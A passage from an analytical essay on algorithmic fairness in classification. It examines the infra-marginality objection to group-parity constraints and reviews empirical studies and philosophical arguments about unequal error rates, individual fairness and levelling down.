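Developers can also cap η directly. Selecting someone whom the single threshold also selects lowers η by a fixed amount, and selecting anyone else raises it by the same amount. In symbols, η equals the average of *f* plus the average of (1 − 2*f*) × *C*. If the true risks are known, *f* is fixed in advance, so a cap on η is a linear constraint on the decisions, and it is easy to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies it. The solution is still a single threshold, which moves from 50% towards τ as the cap tightens.

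Biswas and colleagues contrast this with common group-fairness constraints, which they describe as non-convex and therefore harder to optimise. The contrast is too strong when the true risks are known, because demographic parity, which only requires two averages to match, is then also linear in the decisions. Equalized odds is linear too, and Hardt and colleagues imposed it using linear programming.

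### The experiments

Biswas and colleagues simulated five datasets of 10,000 people each, half of whom have the outcome. Everyone belongs to one of two groups and has two other measured traits, whose distributions can depend on group and outcome. Because the researchers chose these distributions, they could calculate everyone's true risk.

The experiments imposed fairness using the meta-fair algorithm by Celis, Huang, Keswani and Vishnoi. It trains a classifier to balance accuracy against a chosen measure of group fairness, and one setting controls how much weight fairness gets. The experiments used two constraints, demographic parity and equal false discovery rates. A group's false discovery rate is the share of its selected members who don't have the outcome.

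| Dataset | Risks in the two groups | δ | Reported effect of a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Both near 50% | 0.38 | Demographic parity raises error and η by 8–10% |
| S2 | One near 25%, one near 75% | 0.33 | Demographic parity raises error and η by 8–10% |
| S3 | One near 0%, one near 100% | 0.10 | Equal false discovery rates raise error by about 11% and η by about 19% |
| S4 | One near 50%, one far from it | 0.41 and 0.08 | Equal false discovery rates raise error, and the false discovery rates of both groups |
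| S5 | Outcomes easy to predict in one group, hard in the other | Not given | Similar to S4 |

The description of S4 seems to have swapped the groups. It places group 1's risks far from 50% and group 0's close to it, but group 1's δ of 0.41 is possible only if most of its members have risks near 50%. The classifier's accuracy of about 60% in group 1 also fits that δ.

In nearly all the simulations, η was below 10% when accuracy was highest. The design nearly guarantees this, because applying a single 50% threshold to everyone is the most accurate possible rule. The results for the constraints, which raised η in every dataset, are more informative.

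The two real datasets were Adult Income and the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS). Adult Income describes about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the protected attribute is sex. The MEPS task is to predict who uses medical care at least ten times a year, which about 17% do. The protected attribute is race, divided into non-Hispanic white people and everyone else.

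Nobody knows the true risks in these datasets, so Biswas and colleagues used a trained classifier's estimates instead. In effect, η measures the share of the unconstrained classifier's decisions that the constraint changes. Demographic parity changed nearly 70% of decisions in both groups in the medical data. Equalising false discovery rates changed nearly 50% of decisions in both groups in the income data. It also raised the false discovery rate in both groups, to more than 80% in one.

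### How much change does parity require?

In diabetes screening, demographic parity changes decisions for 6% of each group. In the medical result, the constrained classifier changes 70% of decisions, and demographic parity can't explain a change that large. If the unconstrained classifier flagged 17% of people as heavy users of care, flagging nobody would achieve exact parity by changing only 17% of decisions. To reach 70%, the constrained classifier must have newly flagged at least 53% of the whole sample.

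It must also have been wrong about most people. Flagging nobody gives an error rate of 17%, so a classifier trained for accuracy should do at least as well. Reversing 70% of its decisions would raise the error rate to at least 53%, a loss of at least 36 points of accuracy. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) used the same algorithm on five datasets, including two from the same medical survey. Accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points, which is far less than 36 but was the largest loss among the 11 methods they tested.

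In the simulations, the algorithm also seems to have changed more decisions than parity requires in S1 and fewer in S3, which makes it an unreliable guide to what parity requires. In S1, both groups have similar risks, so a single threshold already selects them at similar rates. Demographic parity should therefore change very little, but error and η still rose by 8–10%. In S3, nearly everyone in one group is above the threshold and nearly everyone in the other is below it, so exact parity would change close to half of all decisions. Yet Biswas and colleagues describe the effect of demographic parity in S3 as similar to its effect in S2.

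*Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) compared the meta-fair algorithm with group-specific thresholds on the same data. The table shows the results for the income data and for data on whether law students pass the bar exam, with white and non-white students as the groups.

| | No constraint | Meta-fair algorithm | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: accuracy | 80.6% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
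| Income: gap in selection rates | 26 points | 14 points | 0.5 points |
| Bar exam: accuracy | 90.3% | 22.0% | 89.2% |
| Bar exam: gap in selection rates | 20 points | 49 points, reversed | 0.2 points |

On the bar exam data, the meta-fair algorithm ranked students almost backwards, giving the highest scores to those likely to fail. Moving the thresholds nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by about one point. Comparing the gaps is a little unfair to the meta-fair algorithm, because Goethals and colleagues ran it with its default settings. These aim for equal false discovery rates, not equal selection rates, according to the documentation of AIF360, a free software package for fair machine learning. But neither constraint, sensibly interpreted, requires reversing the ranking. On the income data, the same algorithm hardly changed accuracy, so the large effect that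 Biswas and colleagues found there may depend on their settings.

The best evidence on how many decisions change comes from Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*. They used five methods to impose demographic parity on five datasets, tuned the methods where possible to reach similar accuracy and parity, and counted how many of the original model's decisions changed. Biswas and colleagues made the same calculation for real data.

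| Dataset | Decisions changed by group-specific thresholds | Decisions changed by the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 8.6% | 11.2–18.9% |
| Bank | 3.8% | 1.7–9.4% |
| COMPAS | 16.0% | 13.6–31.1% |
| Credit | 1.0% | 0.4–18.4% |
| Dutch census | 18.2% | 20.7–47.7% |

If one method reaches a given level of parity by changing 9% of decisions, that level requires changing no more than 9%. On this evidence, demographic parity requires changing between almost none and about a sixth of decisions, depending on the dataset. The 6% in diabetes screening is well within that range. A developer who chooses a method carelessly can easily change twice as many decisions as necessary, and sometimes far more.

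Some researchers now try to limit how many decisions change. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) proposes a method that rescales an existing model's predictions and explicitly minimises that number. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) calculates how many changes demographic parity needs, but notes that the calculation leaves out their effect on accuracy. This matters because making the fewest changes does not always cause the least harm, as in the treatment example.

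### Which individuals do the methods change?

Two classifiers with the same accuracy and the same parity can harm different people. Krco and colleagues found that, of the people whose decision changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed under all of them. A person's result can also depend on chance within a single method. Across ten training runs on the income data, one method, EGR, changed an average of 19% of decisions, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in every run. Group-specific thresholds were much more consistent. They changed an average of 8.6% of decisions, and 8.5% of people had their decision changed in every run.

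Many of the changes don't even help to equalise the rates. On the income data, more than 37% of EGR's changes worked against demographic parity, moving women out of the desirable class or men into it. Krco and colleagues point out that some of these changes may help keep the model accurate. The changes are still hard to defend in terms of infra-marginality, unless the original model was wrong about those people.

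Changes of this kind can reverse the order of people within a group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines within-group fairness as requiring that, inside each group, everyone selected has a higher probability of the outcome than everyone who isn't. A separate threshold for each group always satisfies this requirement. In the most extreme violation, the classifier selects only a group's least likely members. A constraint on false discovery rates could encourage this, because selecting less likely members raises the rate in a group whose selected members have the outcome too often.

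Goethals and colleagues measured how much fairness methods reorder people within each group in five datasets. Every method that altered the training data or the training process changed the order. The worst, Learning Fair Representations, left almost no relationship between the old and new rankings of either men or women in the income data. They argue that reordering makes sense only if the original scores were biased within a group, and that developers should otherwise keep the original ranking and move the thresholds.

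Other methods also aim to preserve the order of people within each group. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) requires a fair model to keep a group's scores in their original order and roughly preserve the distances between them. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, train models to be fair both within and between groups, and report that this improves fairness within groups without reducing accuracy or fairness between groups. These methods prevent arbitrary reordering within a group, but people from different groups with the same risk can still get different decisions.

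*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) measures the harm within groups by treating a classifier's decisions as benefits and calculating how unequally people share them. A person gets 0 if the classifier wrongly denies them the good outcome, 1 if its prediction is correct and 2 if it wrongly gives them the good outcome. An inequality index from economics then splits the total into inequality between groups and inequality within them. When researchers tightened a constraint on the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

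Inequality between groups was a tiny part of total inequality to begin with. For one model, it never exceeded about 0.01, while the total reached almost 0.6. Much of the rest is unavoidable, because even a single threshold on true risk makes mistakes, and this index counts every mistake as unfairness. A rise in the index is therefore weaker evidence of infra-marginality than a count of changed decisions.

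### Women of the advantaged race

Biswas and colleagues claim at the start of their paper that a classifier constrained to achieve parity between races "may significantly disadvantage women of the advantaged race". Their experiments do not test this claim, because each uses only one protected attribute (sex for the income data, race for the medical data) and none reports results for women and men of the same race.

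Equalising false positive rates between groups could burden one sex more than the other. In the treatment example, 161 of the 300 members of group A at 15% risk received needless treatment under false positive rate parity. If 80% of the people at that risk were women, about 129 women and 32 men would be treated needlessly. If half of group A were women, that would be 26% of its women and 6% of its men. The rule doesn't refer to sex, and a woman and a man at 15% risk have the same chance of needless treatment. Women bear more of the burden only because more of them are near the threshold, and a different risk distribution could shift it to men.

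Chen and colleagues come closest to a test. They applied each of 11 methods for improving fairness to one protected attribute at a time, and measured how the gap changed for another attribute that the method ignored. The experiments covered five datasets, four types of model and three measures of fairness, with 20 repetitions of each. On average, the gap for the ignored attribute grew in 57.5% of cases.

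That average is less alarming than it looks, because random changes would widen the ignored gap about half the time. The large effects are better evidence, since the ignored gap grew by a large and statistically significant amount in 29% of cases. Results also varied widely by method. The meta-fair algorithm widened the ignored gap in 82% of cases, while Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds did so in 23%. Their method chooses people at random, which may spread the changes more evenly across subgroups.

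One of the worst methods, reject option classification, works much like group-specific thresholds. It gives people near the threshold the good outcome if they are in the disadvantaged group and the bad outcome if they are in the advantaged group. It widened the ignored gap in 85% of cases. According to Chen and colleagues, this happens because a model's predictions tend to be uncertain for white women and non-white men, who each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. When the method corrects for sex, white women gain and non-white men lose, which widens the gap between races. By the same reasoning, correcting for race would make white women lose, as Biswas and colleagues suggest.

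The problem was worse when the two attributes were less positively correlated. In a dataset on loan defaults (with sex and age as the attributes), the methods widened the gap for the attribute they ignored in about 80% of cases, compared with 33–41% in the COMPAS data. When Chen and colleagues asked the methods to correct for both attributes at once, the best of them narrowed the largest gap between any two subgroups in more than 90% of cases, with little extra loss of accuracy. The meta-fair algorithm did so in only 28%.

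Smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Fairness at Every Intersection* (2024), a study of clinical predictions, found that using reject option classification to correct for gender alone, or for race alone, introduced new biases between subgroups of race and gender. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "debiasing paradox", in which helping one group makes an already under-represented subgroup worse off. Its example is a correction for gender that disadvantages women without caring responsibilities, or men who have them.

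These studies make the claim about women of the advantaged race plausible, but they only measure gaps between groups. A wider gap doesn't show that anyone at a given level of risk received a worse decision. To test the claim, researchers would have to calculate η separately for women and men of the advantaged race and check which changes harmed them.

### Comparing people of similar merit

A more recent measure tries to compare like with like without requiring everyone's true risk. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose eight measures of fairness that people with different values can weight and combine. Four of them, which they call infra-marginal, compare only people of similar estimated merit. For the individual version:

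1. Choose a feature that seems a fair basis for the decision. Rahman and colleagues use education for income, the number of earlier offences for COMPAS, a physical health score for medical care and credit history for loans.
2. Use that feature alone to estimate each person's chance of the outcome.
3. Match each person in the smaller group with the person in the other group whose estimate is closest.
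4. Divide the model's predicted probability for the disadvantaged member of each pair by its prediction for the advantaged member, and average the results.

An average of 1 indicates equal treatment, and 0.8 corresponds to a common legal rule of thumb. Using COMPAS data, Rahman and colleagues trained a model to raise this measure, calculated only for people with the positive outcome. The measure reached 0.83, while accuracy fell from about 97% to 94%. Those accuracies are hard to believe for predictions of reoffending. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* reports 65–67% on the same ProPublica data, so one of the features in Rahman and colleagues' version may reveal the outcome.

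One feature is also a crude measure of merit. Two defendants with the same number of earlier offences can have very different risks if one is 20 and the other is 60. If matched defendants in one group are younger on average, an accurate model will give them higher risks and the measure will indicate unfair treatment. This is infra-marginality again, because the people being compared still have different risk distributions. Matching on more features would reduce the problem, but only if those features are a fair basis for the decision.

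Averaging the ratios can also hide unequal treatment. If the disadvantaged member's prediction is half the advantaged member's in one pair and 1.5 times the advantaged member's in another, the average ratio is 1, although the model treated neither pair equally. The degree of infra-marginality avoids this because changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

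## How does this differ from the charge that classifiers are unfair to groups?

People who call a classifier unfair to a group and people who object to group-parity constraints often cite the same figures. In the tax office example, the office uses a single threshold and audits 25% of honest taxpayers in group B and 10% in group A. Critics of the classifier see this gap as an injustice to group B, while critics of parity object that closing it would require the office to audit some people and spare others at the same risk.

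### Two complaints about the same decisions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied the group critique to a court that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high risk score. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average penalties of two groups differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. If those penalties are ten months apart, the COMPAS false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants mean that black defendants who don't reoffend serve about two months longer, on average, than white defendants who don't. Even if the scores are accurate and the court applies the same rule to everyone, these black defendants serve extra time they did nothing to earn.

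| | Group-fairness critique | Infra-marginality objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of concern | A social group, or its members taken together | Each person at a given level of risk |
| Evidence of a wrong | A gap in error rates or selection rates | Different decisions for people at equal risk |
| Remedy | A group-parity constraint | One threshold on accurate risk estimates |
| Who bears the cost of the remedy | People whose decisions change, in either group, and sometimes third parties | Members of the higher-risk group who don't have the outcome, because they still face more errors |

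Both complaints can be true of the same decisions, so the dispute is about which one matters more. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* separates the objections individuals might raise from the reasons to care about differences between groups, but the two complaints don't fit that division neatly. Sharad Goel, in the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Someone who cares only about group B's welfare could accept that argument.

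Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticises most definitions of fairness for encoding the decision maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare between and within groups. Kasy's criticism also applies to the single threshold. A bank that lends to everyone above one level of creditworthiness treats equal risks equally, but it chose that level to make money, and a different level might be better for borrowers.

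### What the impossibility theorems leave open

The infra-marginality objection is easy to confuse with a mathematical result about conflicting definitions of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and so on for every score.
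- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members with the outcome, and *y* the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate, so *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*, which rearranges to:

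*y* = (1 − *x*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. In the tax office example, *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1/4 in group A and 2/3 in group B, so both equations can hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. The office's scores are calibrated but imperfect, so they can't be balanced. Taxpayers who understated their bills have an average score of 43% in A and 67.5% in B, and honest taxpayers have an average score of 14% in A and 22% in B.

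Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, using the identity that links the COMPAS false positive rates to the base rates.

Neither theorem implies that any particular condition should be given up. Kleinberg and colleagues write that they are not recommending how to handle the conflict, and a reader who cares most about error rates could accept their proof and give up calibration. The infra-marginality objection is specifically to equalising rates between groups, and it applies even when the conditions don't conflict. When base rates are equal, for example, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions but makes the scores useless for deciding whom to treat or audit.

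The objection doesn't favour Northpointe's test over ProPublica's, either. Northpointe wanted flagged people to have the outcome equally often in each group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that a single threshold generally violates this requirement even when each person's score is their true risk. They use a stricter version, called predictive parity, which also requires unflagged people to have the outcome equally often in each group. Their algorithm finds the best decisions that satisfy it, using a separate rule for each group and making some decisions at random.

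Imposing predictive parity can therefore do the same kind of harm as equalising error rates. Audits find an understatement 60% of the time in group A and 70% in group B, while 10% of the unaudited returns are understated in both. The office could achieve predictive parity by also auditing 100 of the 500 returns in B that have a 10% risk of understatement, chosen at random. Its audits of B would then succeed 360 times out of 600, or 60%, and 10% of the remaining returns would still be understated. Although there are less wasteful ways to satisfy the definition, this one does so by pointlessly auditing 100 members of the disadvantaged group.

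### Similar treatment for similar people

The complaint that parity treats equal risks unequally sounds like an appeal to individual fairness, the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle its standard form. It starts from a public measure of how different any two people are for the task at hand. The classifier may decide partly by lot, but the chances it gives two people can differ by no more than the distance between them:

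*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* is the distance between people *x* and *y*, *M* gives each person's chances of each decision, and *D* is the difference between the two people's chances.

Dwork and colleagues share some of the worry about parity. A firm can achieve demographic parity by deliberately choosing the wrong members of a group, perhaps to make the group look bad, and individual fairness rules this out. But it requires a measure of how similar people are, which they describe as one of the most challenging parts of the approach. Risk is an obvious candidate, but they also allow adjusted measures, which they compare to how some college admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. With an adjusted measure, two people at the same risk may count as different, and a separate threshold for each group may count as fair.

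A single threshold violates individual fairness even if the distance between two people is just the difference in their risks. With a 40% threshold, the tax office would be certain to audit someone at 41% risk and certain not to audit someone at 39%, though the distance between them is only 0.02. To comply, it would have to raise the chance of an audit gradually as risk rises. Returns in the example are at 10%, 50% or 90% risk, so the chance of an audit could rise by at most 40 percentage points from one level to the next. If the 40% threshold correctly reflects the value of an audit, the best rule that complies would audit no returns at 10% risk, 40% of those at 50% risk and 80% of those at 90% risk.

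This rule would also narrow the gap between the groups. The office would audit 10% of A and 30% of B, compared with 20% and 50% under the single threshold. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees roughly equal selection rates only if the groups' distributions are close in earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. Here that distance is 0.2, so individual fairness permits a gap of at most 20 points. But the office would not audit many returns worth auditing, including a fifth of those at 90% risk.

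Individual fairness suits prices better than yes-or-no decisions because prices can rise smoothly with risk. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes measuring similarity between policyholders by expected loss, and checks how sharply premiums change between similar policyholders. For yes-or-no decisions, the infra-marginality objection rests on the narrower principle that people at exactly the same risk should get the same decision. A sudden change at the threshold is acceptable under this objection because the people just on either side have very little at stake, on average.

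### More groups, more constraints

A classifier can satisfy parity for each race and each gender while treating some combinations of the two very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that selects all the black men and all the white women. It selects half of each race and half of each gender, but none of the black women or white men. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes similar failures as common among standard fairness methods.

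As a remedy, Kearns and colleagues propose requiring parity across a very large collection of subgroups. Even checking whether a classifier complies is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often manage it in practice. The researchers train the classifier as a game in which one player improves the classifier and the other searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, which the first must then reduce. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across all the subgroups that a simple formula could define from 18 protected attributes.

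In the black men and white women example, Kearns and colleagues also suppose that the outcome has nothing to do with race or gender. If people's risks don't differ for any other reason, the classifier is treating people with equal risk differently, so the infra-marginality objection applies too. The two approaches lead to different conclusions when risk differs between subgroups. Parity between two races may require two thresholds, and parity between the four combinations of race and gender may require four. Each further division can create new pairs of people who have the same risk but face different thresholds.

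The process also has no natural end. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the subgroup of people it misclassified, so someone has to decide which subgroups count. They mention a related approach, multicalibration, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which requires risk scores to be accurate within many subgroups. Multicalibration fits the infra-marginality objection well, because better estimates for a neglected subgroup make a single threshold fairer to its members without forcing any subgroup's rates to match another's.

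### When parity makes the better-off group worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to parity because developers often achieve it by levelling down, making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Their example is a system for predicting lung cancer that underestimates Black patients' risk and so misses more of their cancers. Developers can flag more of the borderline Black patients, but this causes more false alarms. If they decide that any more false alarms would be unacceptable, they can still close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

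Levelling down is common because the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity usually changes borderline decisions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, on income and credit data. In both cases, parity came partly from raising one group's rate and partly from lowering the other's. Developers can easily miss this drop because fairness reports tend to give only the gap between groups. Sometimes every group does worse, as in a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite. Most fairness methods in that study narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

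The proposed remedy is a minimum rate constraint, such as requiring the system to find at least a certain share of the cancers in each group. The system doesn't have to perform worse for a group that already exceeds the minimum.

This would prevent levelling down but not infra-marginality. In the treatment example, the way to achieve equal opportunity with the smallest total loss was to level down group B, the disadvantaged group. If doctors instead had to keep B at its original true positive rate and raise A to match, B would lose nothing, but 214 members of A would get a treatment that isn't worthwhile for them. Mittelstadt and colleagues would count the higher rate as an improvement for A, although the decision would be worse for each of those 214 people.

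The two objections can also disagree in the other direction. In the lung cancer example, the system's scores are too low for Black patients, so flagging more of them may hold them to the same threshold of true risk as white patients. The infra-marginality objection supports this change because it moves decisions closer to a single threshold.

### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

If unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, removing them may justify some harm to individuals. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, uses a grading example to argue that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. A teacher marks essays from two sections of a course, and each essay truly deserves an A or a B.

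| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Essays that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Essays given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Essays wrongly given a B | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A essays given a B (false positive rate) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that the teacher is unfair to his section, since students there who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that a B is wrong 20% of the time in both sections, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long argues that if members of a group have no reason to prefer being in the other group, they have no grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair to their group.

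One reply is that Filbert's risk of a mistake depends on what we already know about him. Given that he got a B, the chance of a mistake was 20% in either section. Given that he deserved an A, it was 40% in section 2, where he was, and 10% in section 1. But if the teacher marks every essay by the same standard, moving Filbert and his essay to section 1 would not change his grade. The false positive rates of 40% and 10% differ because more of section 2's A essays look like B essays, not because the teacher treated Filbert's essay differently.

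Long also imagines a court that uses COMPAS scores to give money to high-risk defendants instead of detaining them. Equalising false positive rates would then mean setting a higher threshold for black defendants, and denying the money to some who would have received it if they were white. If unequal rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would give the court at least some reason to do this, which Long finds implausible. A defender of equal error rates can reply that the unfairness lies in unequal burdens, so the rates matter only when being flagged is bad for people. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that unequal error rates are unfair whatever the decision is for.

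Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a counterexample in which even the base rates are equal. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the label as a risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

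| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm predicts as well as anyone could from the coins' labels, and it ignores which room each coin is in. It still violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, satisfying only calibration within groups. Hedden connects this directly to infra-marginality, since the coins in room B have chances of heads closer to 50% and so are harder to predict.

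The most serious reply to Hedden's example is that rooms are not like races. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper arguing that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score depends on what other people with similar records did. Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic, but replies that one fair algorithm with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness does not require equal rates. Hedden adds that even if people's features came from an unjust process, the algorithm would still be fair to both rooms if people were assigned to them at random. But random assignment removes the connection critics care about most, between group membership and the disadvantages that shape members' records.

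The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a version of the group critique that keeps this connection. Grant (2023) argues that poor people who would repay a loan have trouble proving it, because they share many features with people who would not. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Filbert would have a better complaint of this kind if his section had worse teaching and even its best students wrote essays that looked like B essays. Marking every essay by the same standard would then pass on that disadvantage. The infra-marginality objection shows only that changing the threshold is a poor remedy for this. A lower standard for the whole section would help Filbert but also students whose essays deserved a B, whereas evidence that distinguished him from those students would help only him.

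Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their social group. This principle could support either side. If only a future crime justifies detention, people who won't reoffend are equal in the relevant way, and the principle requires equal false positive rates. If a high risk is enough, people at the same risk are equal, and the principle supports a single threshold. Much of the disagreement about error rates is about which of these justifies detention. The argument for risk is that a judge can act on it, whereas nobody knows at the time of the decision which defendants will reoffend, while the argument for the outcome is that an innocent person's claim not to be jailed doesn't depend on what a judge knows.

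*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) takes a middle position. Hellman argues that a score's accuracy matters to what we should believe about someone, while fairness is mostly about how we should treat them. The balance of errors is relevant to that treatment. If a tool makes many false positives for each false negative in one group but not in the other, its users may be weighing the two errors differently for each group, or the data may reflect past injustice. Hellman regards the difference as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) likewise treat it as initial evidence that a decision maker doesn't care equally about both groups.

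As evidence, this ratio has the usual weakness of an infra-marginal statistic, which is that it can differ between groups even when errors are weighed identically for everyone. The tax office weighs them identically, yet it makes one false positive per false negative in group A and three per false negative in group B. But critics of parity can accept Hellman's main remedy, which is to make the predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the algorithm use race to learn which facts are informative for which group. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants.

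Lazar and Stone (2023), also discussed in the encyclopedia, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. Meeting this standard also requires better predictions, but not different thresholds for people at the same risk.

According to the encyclopedia's summary, Hu (2025) argues that an imperfect score can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so it is wrong to say that a score means the same thing for everyone. The COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race but overstated women's risk. This argument weakens any defence of a single threshold that relies only on calibration between two races. It doesn't support equalising error rates instead, because that has the same difficulty with multiple groups.

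Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to keep both kinds of criteria. According to the encyclopedia, Beigang would apply them to matched people from the two groups who are alike in every respect except the trait in question. If matched people also have the same risks, the two sets have the same risk distribution, so a single threshold gives them equal error rates and the conflict disappears. Deciding what to match on is difficult. Some philosophers argue that income and neighbourhood are part of what race is in a segregated society, so matching on them would hide the disadvantage the comparison is supposed to detect.

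### Do people think unequal accuracy is fair?

Tong and colleagues designed their survey on cancer prediction to find out whether people's judgements of fairness take differences between groups into account. Most of the 28 questions gave the accuracy of the separate models for two unnamed races, and some also said how much training data there was for each. The 85 participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). For example, if the separate models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B, the options were:

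- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for race A and 78% for race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When they had no information about the separate models, they gave the highest ratings to equal accuracy at the higher level. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it significantly higher than equal accuracy at the average level, but the evidence that they preferred it to equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker.

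The reason for the gap also seemed to matter. When race A had more training data and a more accurate model, participants' ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly, perhaps because they blamed the gap on the data. When race A had more data but a less accurate model, participants rated the system that kept the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants inferred that cancer was harder to predict in race A.

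The preference for keeping the gap is odd, because 88% accuracy for both races is better for race B and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the accuracy of the separate models. Some may also have doubted that the better system was possible. If either explanation is right, the result is weak evidence that people object to parity because it harms individuals.

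The participants were also an unusual group. Tong and colleagues recruited them through a university computer science department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as inconsistent or hasty answers. The researchers never mentioned base rates or thresholds in the survey, and none of the options described two patients at the same risk who got different decisions, so they didn't ask participants about the choice that divides critics of parity from its defenders.

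## What if the risk estimates are wrong?

The objection to parity is that some people get a different decision although their risk has not changed. But a designer can only estimate risk, from records that may be wrong, incomplete or missing. If the estimates are too high for one group, applying the same threshold to everyone's estimates means applying different thresholds to their true risk. A parity constraint that changes the threshold might then correct decisions instead of making them worse.

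### When records exaggerate one group's risk

Suppose the tax office's auditors have been harsher on group B. They record an understatement in group A only when there is one, but in group B they also count innocent slips, and so record one for a quarter of honest taxpayers. A model trained on these records gives a member of group B with a true risk of *r* a recorded risk of *r* + ¼(1 − *r*), so a true risk of 20% becomes 40%. If the office audits everyone with a recorded risk above 40%, it audits members of group A whose true risk is above 40% and members of group B whose true risk is above 20%.

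Suppose also that 40% is the right threshold on true risk, and that every taxpayer has a true risk of 10%, 30%, 50% or 90%. Each group has 1,000 members, including 200 at 30% and 200 at 50%. In group A, 300 members are above 40%. The model scores the 200 members of B whose true risk is 30% at 47.5%, so the office audits them. It does not audit the members of A with the same true risk. The table shows three versions of group B, and what happens if the office achieves demographic parity in the way that looks cheapest from its records.

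| Members of B truly above 40% risk | Members of B audited without parity | Wrong decisions without parity | Wrong decisions with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
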